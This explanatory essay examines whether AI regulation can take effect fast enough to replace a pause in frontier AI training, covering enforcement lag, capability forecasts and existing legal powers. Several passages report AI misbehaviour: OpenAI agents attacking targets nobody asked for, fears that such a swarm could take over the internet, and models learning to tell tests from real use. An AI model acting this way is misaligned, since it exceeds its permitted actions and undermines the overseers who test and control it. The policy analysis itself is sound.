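# Whether AI law can be enforced in time to replace a pause in AI research

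## The case for pausing AI research and the case for regulating it instead

Governments require companies to show that aircraft, medicines and many other dangerous products are safe before selling them. No government had a comparable system for artificial intelligence (AI) when the technology began to advance quickly in the early 2020s, and building one takes years. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want a pause, or moratorium, in which some AI research or training would stop, by agreement or by order, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Others argue that good laws, properly enforced, would make a pause unnecessary. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether laws can take effect in time to prevent harm.

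Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most proposals for a pause would stop training, the long computation that turns data into a working model.

### The open letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is the best-known call for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this open letter on March 22, 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, eight days earlier. The letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

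The institute proposed two uses for the pause. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, until systems that followed the protocols were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers build the governance that AI lacked, much of which requires legislation. The institute wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarks to tell synthetic material from real. It also wanted auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

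The institute followed the letter on March 31 with *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the pause would affect only the few companies able to train such large models, and would leave alone most AI research and products already on the market. It proposed defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total amount of computation in a training run, so that a pause would cover runs above some cut-off, or compute threshold. Several later AI laws use a compute threshold. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

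The institute conceded that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so its staff did not expect the law to be ready when the minimum pause ended. They hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate, and that the proposal would prompt politicians to act.

The letter drew 31,810 signatures. In the first days, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Pranksters added a few false names after the text leaked early. When Fortune (2023) first reported the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The leading labs went on to train more powerful models, and no government ordered them to stop.

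### Why law tends to arrive late

The worry behind the letter is older than modern AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued that new technologies develop ever faster while the law, if anything, slows down, because legislatures deadlock, regulations become rigid and courts move slowly. He argued that this leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules. The claim that technology changes faster than law can respond is called the pacing problem. Critics doubt that anyone can compare the two speeds so simply.

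In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judged that even the policies then under way were at least a year behind the technology.

Even a legislature that acts quickly would face a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments could easily change its course, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to predict the air pollution they would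 cause. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that politics also makes later control harder, because people and institutions adjust to the technology and those with an interest in its survival then obstruct control.

Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but it would not help a parliament choose the right rule if it doesn't understand the risks. Amodei gives this lack of knowledge as Anthropic's reason for holding back in 2023 and 2024. The company expected that AI might one day help build biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed statute might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Amodei saw the same problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort.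 Anthropic therefore backed laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The reasoning has merit, but it comes from a company that stricter rules would have bound.

### Four positions

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute argued for a pause to give the law time to catch up, mainly because it thought companies in a race would not slow down one at a time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) proposed a more demanding version. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Only if the talks failed would he restart, as slowly as competition with China allowed. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to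 build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) safely, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. His plan therefore depends on an international agreement, which a national statute could not replace.

Amodei favors regulating AI instead of pausing research, though his reasons have shifted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that the 2023 pause proposals made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day were too weak to show the behavior that worried people, so studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This uses the early half of Collingridge's dilemma as an argument against a pause, since stopping before the danger is visible gives researchers more time but no way to learn about the danger. The objection was fair in 2023 but has since lost its force,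 as Amodei himself now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants something like the American aviation regulator instead of a pause, with compulsory testing of the most powerful models and a government able to block the dangerous ones.

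David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, opposes both a slowdown and the rules that would impose one. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he was among those who argued that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. He also holds that new rules would harm competition because small companies often cannot absorb the cost of compliance as large ones can. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" an alarmed researcher's resignation from Anthropic. His economic argument does not depend on that suspicion. Amodei grants a related point, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that their rules can end up both burdensome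 and useless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about smarter-than-human AI for more than two decades, wants AI development stopped indefinitely. He refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. In TIME that March, he wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that the main danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate beforehand what happens then, and that a lab might cross the critical line without noticing. If he is right, ordinary regulation cannot suffice. It relies on someone knowing where the line is, and it usually improves by learning from accidents, which doesn't help if the first accident is one we can't recover from.

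A softer version of a pause has wide support. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

### From pausing to "pacing the frontier"

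By mid-2026 much of the debate had moved to a slowdown, which would deliberately limit how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it. Supporters call this "pacing the frontier", a phrase easily confused with the pacing problem. Their main concern is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each generation helps build the next in a self-reinforcing loop.

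Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) recounts. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed on July 28. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They explained that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

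This request was smaller than the institute's in 2023, but some of the people making it ran the labs. The institute had wanted labs to stop at once, while the employees wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Within weeks, Amodei decided that pacing AI development had become necessary. His essay of September 12 gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing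 outside evaluators inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz reports that three rivals, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details needed work. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft was less enthusiastic. He supported independent evaluators but objected to a handful of organizations controlling the technology. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering", and China gave no sign that it planned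 to slow down. That matters to Amodei's scheme because he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead.

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September essay. On November 30 Amodei published his outline for a statute, which includes a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He now argued that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. According to VandeHei and Allen, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic would go further and stop training new models altogether. If Amodei's September estimate is right, the swarm he fears could appear between March and September 2027.

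### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. He argued that compliance is a fixed cost that a big lab with one family of models can afford, but that it would crush the many small custom models businesses now use. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too mild because big business created the rules in the first place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asks why the company winning that race, which was then preparing to go public, should set the terms for everyone else.

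Sacks's argument leads to fewer rules, while Karpf's leads to rules written by someone other than Amodei. Neither argument shows that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a true warning. The cost to small firms also depends on how the law is written. Anthropic's June proposal would require testing only above a compute threshold, which would spare most startups. It would also exempt small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which have long worried safety advocates.

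In September Sacks said the labs should prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since let in outside evaluators and delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of the company's research carried on. This suggests that Anthropic is willing to make some sacrifice, but that one company achieves little by slowing down before the others.

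### In force, applicable, enforced

Whether a law will arrive in time depends on whether "arrive" means being in force, applicable or enforced. A law is in force once it legally exists, applicable once its duties bind the people it covers, and enforced once an authority acts against those who break it. Legislators often separate the first two dates so that companies can prepare and regulators can hire staff and write guidance. The third date depends on whether the authority has the powers, evidence and will to act.

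The European Union's AI Act illustrates the gaps between a law's entry into force and its enforcement. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, became applicable on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine those companies on August 2, 2026. Counting the Act as protection from the day it entered into force would therefore have been two years too early, and enforcement begins only when the Commission uses its power to fine.

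The useful measure is therefore the enforcement lag, the time between recognizing a risk and first being able to detect and stop a breach of the rule against it. A pause has this lag too. Companies can agree to a voluntary pause overnight, but any of them can abandon it just as fast. A government moratorium, which the 2023 letter proposed as a fallback, would bind them, but it would have to pass through the same three stages as any other law. At the pace of the AI Act, the letter's proposed six months would have passed before companies were required to pause.

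## How to compare the speed of AI with the speed of law

A law can be enforced in time if its enforcement lag is shorter than the deadline, which is the time left before the harm the law is supposed to prevent. Most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use for the lag and the deadline.

### Adding up the stages

The table divides the lag into seven stages and gives each an invented, round length.

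| Stage | What has to happen | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize | A government accepts that the risk needs a law | 6 |
| Enact | The legislature passes the law | 12 |
| Wait | Companies prepare until the law's duties apply | 12 |
| Write rules | An agency turns general duties into detailed ones | 12 |
| Staff | The regulator hires people who can do the work | 6 |
| Detect | The regulator finds a breach and gathers proof | 4 |
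| Sanction | An authority makes the company stop | 2 |

If each stage starts only when the one before it ends, the lag is the sum of all seven, or 54 months. If the harm is 48 months away, the law comes six months too late.

A government can shorten the lag without hurrying anyone. While companies use the waiting period to prepare, the agency can write its detailed rules. Two stages that run side by side take only as long as the longer one, so the sum becomes:

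lag = recognize + enact + (the longer of wait and write rules) + staff + detect + sanction

The lag is now 6 + 12 + 12 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 42 months, so the same law is six months early. If the rules took 18 months instead of 12, the lag would be 48 months and the six-month margin would be gone.

Hiring could overlap with the same waiting period, which would cut the lag to 36 months. Once a stage runs alongside a longer one, speeding it up doesn't shorten the lag further. Other stages have to happen in sequence, because a legislature won't pass a law against a risk it does not recognize, and a regulator cannot find a breach of a duty that doesn't apply yet.

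Many companies begin to comply with a law well before anyone can punish them, so the law may do some good before the lag is over. The lag measures how long it takes before the law can stop a company that would rather not comply. With AI, it is often right to plan for such a company, since a single lab might be enough to cause the harm. If a government has already recognized the risk, only the remaining stages count toward the lag, starting from today.

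### Choosing a deadline

The deadline for a law depends on the danger it addresses. A law against fake nude images is already too late for the first victims, while one meant to keep AI under human control will be too late only if it takes effect after there are systems able to escape that control.

New releases are the most visible sign of AI's speed. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, one company would release about 30 models while an agency spent a year writing one rule. No legislature works that fast, so if laws were judged by whether they kept pace with releases, every new law would fail, however well it worked.

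Release dates are also a poor guide to danger. As a coding agent, Neon roughly matched two of Anthropic's models at about half the cost, which helps customers but adds little new danger. The most capable models may not be public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. The interval between releases does help show how often a rule that names particular models or tests would need revision.

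Measured growth in capability is a better basis for a deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* similarly reports that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four.

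A law's lag can be turned into a number of doublings:

growth during the lag = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it would grow 64-fold (2^6) in the 42 months before the regulator could act under the law above. If it doubles every four months, it would grow about 1,400-fold (2^10.5). Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a small change in the growth rate makes a large difference when a law takes this long to enforce.

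The same trend gives a deadline only if we know what length of task is dangerous. If the danger began at tasks 16 times longer than today's, it would be four doublings away, or 28 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster. But nobody knows the right multiple. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to use task length to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers. They found it unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to test.

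### Measuring the speed inside a lab

METR has also tried to measure how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

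The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Suppose a danger would have been 24 months away at the old pace. It would be 12 months away at twice that pace, 17 months away at 1.4 times, and between 8 and 22 months away across the full range. A law with an 18-month lag could therefore be about 4 months early or 10 months late.

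Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave legislators relying on a conclusion without being able to read most of the best evidence for it.

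Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People still supervised the work, so "led" does not mean that Claude worked alone.

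If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in early 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Either estimate could easily be wrong, because the last tasks people hand over tend to be the hardest to automate.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict when companies will develop what it calls the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their update combined several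 methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the results that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", or judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
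| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that assumes software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods are far from independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so a mistake in either would change several rows at once. The February date also depends on an assumption about the recent past. When the group added the assumption that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the model gave a later date.

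These forecasts change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A median is the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance that the event has happened. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. At the time, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's report implied three months later, a miss the forecasters published themselves. A legislature that had adopted the late-2029 median as its deadline would have had to move that deadline more than a year earlier, in less time than most bills take to get a committee hearing.

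Other informed people give a wide range of dates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of over 60% that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

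### Reasons to expect more time

Tadepalli (2026) makes the economist-style objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. After largely confirming METR's findings, Tadepalli decided that people were reading too much into them. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, not whether automated researchers could quickly build an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Building one might require data from fields where data is slow to collect. Lifland and colleagues give such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to that acceleration, and the self-improving loop is weaker than it looks.

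If Tadepalli is right, a rule about AI that can outperform every expert would have a later deadline, but a rule about letting AI run a lab's research would not, because its deadline is when that research is automated.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused old ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

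Those weaknesses involve the kind of judgment an automated researcher would need, so the test is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates. It is weaker evidence about late 2027, because Epoch measured the models once and Anthropic's figures suggest that a lot can change in six months. A lab may also get more out of its models than Epoch did by running far more of them and giving them problems whose answers a computer can check.

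*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slow process by which organizations change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous and institutions insist on testing. On this view, legislators have a long time after a model's release to see problems and respond to them.

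This argument is strong for harms that depend on adoption, such as biased hiring software or the loss of jobs. Adoption matters much less for a danger that begins inside a lab. Automated AI research needs only one user, the company that built the model. The 2026 attack on outside targets by a swarm of OpenAI agents didn't depend on other businesses reorganizing either. So both schools can be right about their own examples, and a legislator should ask whether a given harm needs many users or only one.

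### Planning for an uncertain date

A law that arrives exactly on the median date has only an even chance of being in time. How much earlier it should come depends on the relative costs of being early and being late. Suppose each month of lateness does nine times as much damage as a month of being early. The cheapest plan then aims for the date by which there is a 10% chance that the danger has already arrived:

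acceptable chance of being late = cost of early month ÷ (cost of early month + cost of late month) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

This explains some of the dispute between people who roughly agree about the forecasts. Someone who thinks an AI disaster would be permanent should plan for the early end of the range, even if they expect the danger to come later, while someone more worried about bad regulation should plan for a date nearer the middle.

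SB 27, a California bill, would limit how much of their computing power the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, starting April 1, 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill and calls that start date very fast for a legislature, but warns that it could still be too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and the others' medians fall later that year. The bill would not require independent checks of the developers' reports until October 2028, 17 months after Kokotajlo's date. On his forecast, the limits would apply just in time, but for more than a year nobody outside the companies could reliably tell whether the companies were complying.

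### What European experts expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked European specialists whether governments could keep up with technological change. It used a policy Delphi, a survey in rounds meant to bring out disagreements as well as common ground. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and European Union institutions. Twenty-nine took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 answering both. The second round asked mainly about specific policies suggested in the first, so it did not test whether people would change their earlier answers.

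In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. Only 9% thought it likely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons in the next few years. Respondents also rated what would be important for keeping the EU's rules useful as AI changed: 84% chose money and staff for enforcement, 78% chose updating the law through detailed rules, and 61% chose a definition of AI that isn't tied to particular technologies. Eighty percent rejected continuing to rely on the industry to regulate itself.

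These percentages come from a small panel, in which 81% is about 18 people. Industry supplied only two respondents in the first round and one in the second, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have favored formal regulation. The panel also answered before the acceleration of 2026, so its answers don't show how short the deadline is now. Its most useful finding is that people who thought governments would fall behind still put more weight on the staff who enforce a law than on clever wording. In the seven-stage sum, a well-drafted statute therefore gains little if the regulator then spends years hiring.

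One respondent said that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. Another called the idea that regulation always lags "an old argument and not universally true".

### Whether law and technology are in a race

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses developed that second criticism in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She argues that describing law as racing technology hides the specific problem in each case. Most inventions cause no legal trouble and need no new statute. When one does cause trouble, the problem may be that no rule covers a harmful new activity, that it is unclear how an old rule applies, that an old rule covers too much or too little, or that an old rule has lost its purpose. Each problem needs its own solution, which a general call for faster law does not provide.

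This improves the method because the law's lag differs from one kind of gap to another. If the problem is doubt about an old rule, a court decision or official guidance may settle it, and the time for passing a statute need not be counted. If no rule exists, every stage counts. The most serious frontier risks often fall into this second group, because a government may want a lab to test a model or delay using it long before anyone suffers harm, and older law seldom requires either. Bennett Moses is right to ask for the particular gap, but identifying it does not shorten the time needed to fill it.

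Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that the law has fewer gaps than people suppose. The general law of contracts, fraud and injury already covers most harm from new technology, he says, because it concerns what people do to each other, whatever tools they use. He accepts that writing rules is slow, and says a detailed rule may be written for "a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives". He therefore prefers to let judges apply broad principles to each new case. He thinks statutes aimed at a technology mostly help big companies and give officials too much freedom to choose their targets.

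Dickinson's chief example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers and widened in 1996 to cover almost any computer connected to the internet. Employers and prosecutors could use it against workers who had merely broken office rules about computer use, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. The Act's history is a good warning against writing broad criminal laws for a technology that is about to change. It also counts against Dickinson's confidence in judges, since the lower courts disagreed about the law for decades before the Supreme Court settled it.

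The larger difficulty is that courts usually act after someone has suffered harm and sued. That can work well when harms are small, frequent and easy to trace, because companies learn from each case what to avoid. It helps little if a disaster leaves nobody able to collect damages.

### The value of waiting

Even a legislature that could act at once might do better to wait. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which early action can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the report, which does not recommend specific policies.

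Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, favors waiting. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that can build a factory, but doesn't have to, may gain by waiting until it knows more about demand. Similarly, a government that delays a law keeps the freedom to write a better one later. Rinehart adds that existing powers offer some protection in the meantime, and that rushed state laws are a poor answer to speculative risks.

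Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed rule has an even chance of being right. If it is right, it prevents 100 units of harm, and if it is wrong, it does 40 units of lasting damage. Passing it now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 units. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the rule is right and can pass it only if it is, but some harm will happen during the delay. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − harm from delay), so it is better than passing the rule now if the delay causes less than 40 units of harm.

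If the year's delay makes the law miss a disaster altogether, the harm from delay is the full 100 and waiting is worth nothing. The government can wait no longer than the deadline minus the lag. In the first example, harm is 48 months away and the lag is 42 months, so the government could wait six months. Each month of learning after that would make the law another month late.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when building on wild land cannot be undone, holding back preserves the option to build later. For AI, this can be a reason to delay the technology instead of the law, because a bad statute can at least be repealed. Rinehart's argument is strongest where the harm from AI is reversible and the harm from regulation is not. But industries grow up around regulations and repeal can take decades, so both regulation and AI development can be harder to undo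 than their defenders think.

Waiting also helps only if it produces information. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, but detection needs access to what the companies know. Anthropic chose to give METR access and decided what METR could publish. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A government could therefore wait a year and learn little. A law that requires companies to disclose what they know would make the wait more useful, but that law would also take time to take effect.

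## What governments can enforce with the powers they already have

Enforcing an existing law skips the slowest stages of the enforcement lag. The legislature has already voted, the duties already apply, and there is usually an authority or court that knows how to handle a case. In the seven-stage example, finding a breach and stopping it took only 6 of the 54 months. But legislators wrote these laws for other problems, and the most serious frontier risks may begin inside a lab, before there is a product or a victim.

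| Power | Who can use it | How soon | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | National privacy authorities | Days for an emergency order, years for a final decision | Yes, if it uses personal data |
| Consumer protection | Mainly state and federal officials | Usually years to a judgment | Rarely; it covers products and marketing |
| Product liability | Injured people and their families | After an injury, then usually years | No |
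| Court injunctions | Anyone with a legal right to sue | Weeks if a judge sees urgency, otherwise years | Sometimes, if the training itself breaks a law |
| Executive powers | The president and federal agencies | Days to months | Reporting, yes; stopping it, untested |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent. Developers train language models on huge collections of text that include personal data, so the regulation covers training as well as products.

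On March 30, 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order needed no new legislation and came eight days after the open letter calling for a pause. It followed a data breach on March 20 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on April 28 after telling users more about how it used their data and giving them a way to object to the use of that data in training.

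The rest of the case went slowly. The Garante adopted its final decision on November 2, 2024, and announced it that December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante said OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before training began, had told users too little, had no system for checking their ages, and had not run an earlier information campaign ordered in 2023.

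OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The Rome court suspended it on March 21, 2025, and annulled it on March 18, 2026. Rijo, in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, explains that the court decided the case under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, which puts in charge the authority of the country where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had no European base in March 2023, so the Garante could act alone. But OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante had finished, and the court held that Italy lost jurisdiction at that point. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the court did not find OpenAI innocent. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe, which did not survive.

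The Garante changed how ChatGPT worked within a month, but three years later its fine was gone and the charge about training remained unresolved. Against a fast-moving danger, the emergency order matters more than the fine, and it worked, but it only stopped a service in one country. OpenAI could keep training models in the United States, and a lab with a sound legal basis for its data could train a very dangerous model without breaking the GDPR.

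### Consumer protection and product liability

American consumer law mostly concerns what companies sell and what they say about it. State attorneys general can sue under these laws without waiting for Congress. Florida's Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT, and that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and left children addicted. EPIC, a privacy research group, reports that the state wants the court to declare the sale and marketing of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to restrict how OpenAI collects children's data.

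A consumer protection case could make a chatbot safer for its users. But it depends on a gap between what a company promises and what it delivers, and it is hard to accuse a lab of hiding the danger when it openly calls its work dangerous. A lab could also stay within consumer law by not releasing its riskiest model.

Product liability lets injured people claim damages for a defective product. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe seven new suits of this kind by victims and their families against OpenAI. Courts take time to decide such cases, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which follows them, listed another suit against OpenAI, *Turner-Scott*, as still active in May 2026. Fear of paying damages may lead a company to improve its product long before a verdict, but it does little to make the company careful with a model that nobody outside the company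 has bought or used.

### Asking a court to stop the labs

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A court can issue one before harm occurs, so it is the best answer to the complaint that courts always come too late. It can also apply to training. According to Law360's *3 Suits Say Meta, Anthropic Pirating Books In AI 'Arms Race'*, publishers and the novelist Scott Turow have asked for an order that could bar Meta and Anthropic from using copyrighted works to train models. Even if the plaintiffs win, the companies could train on other material.

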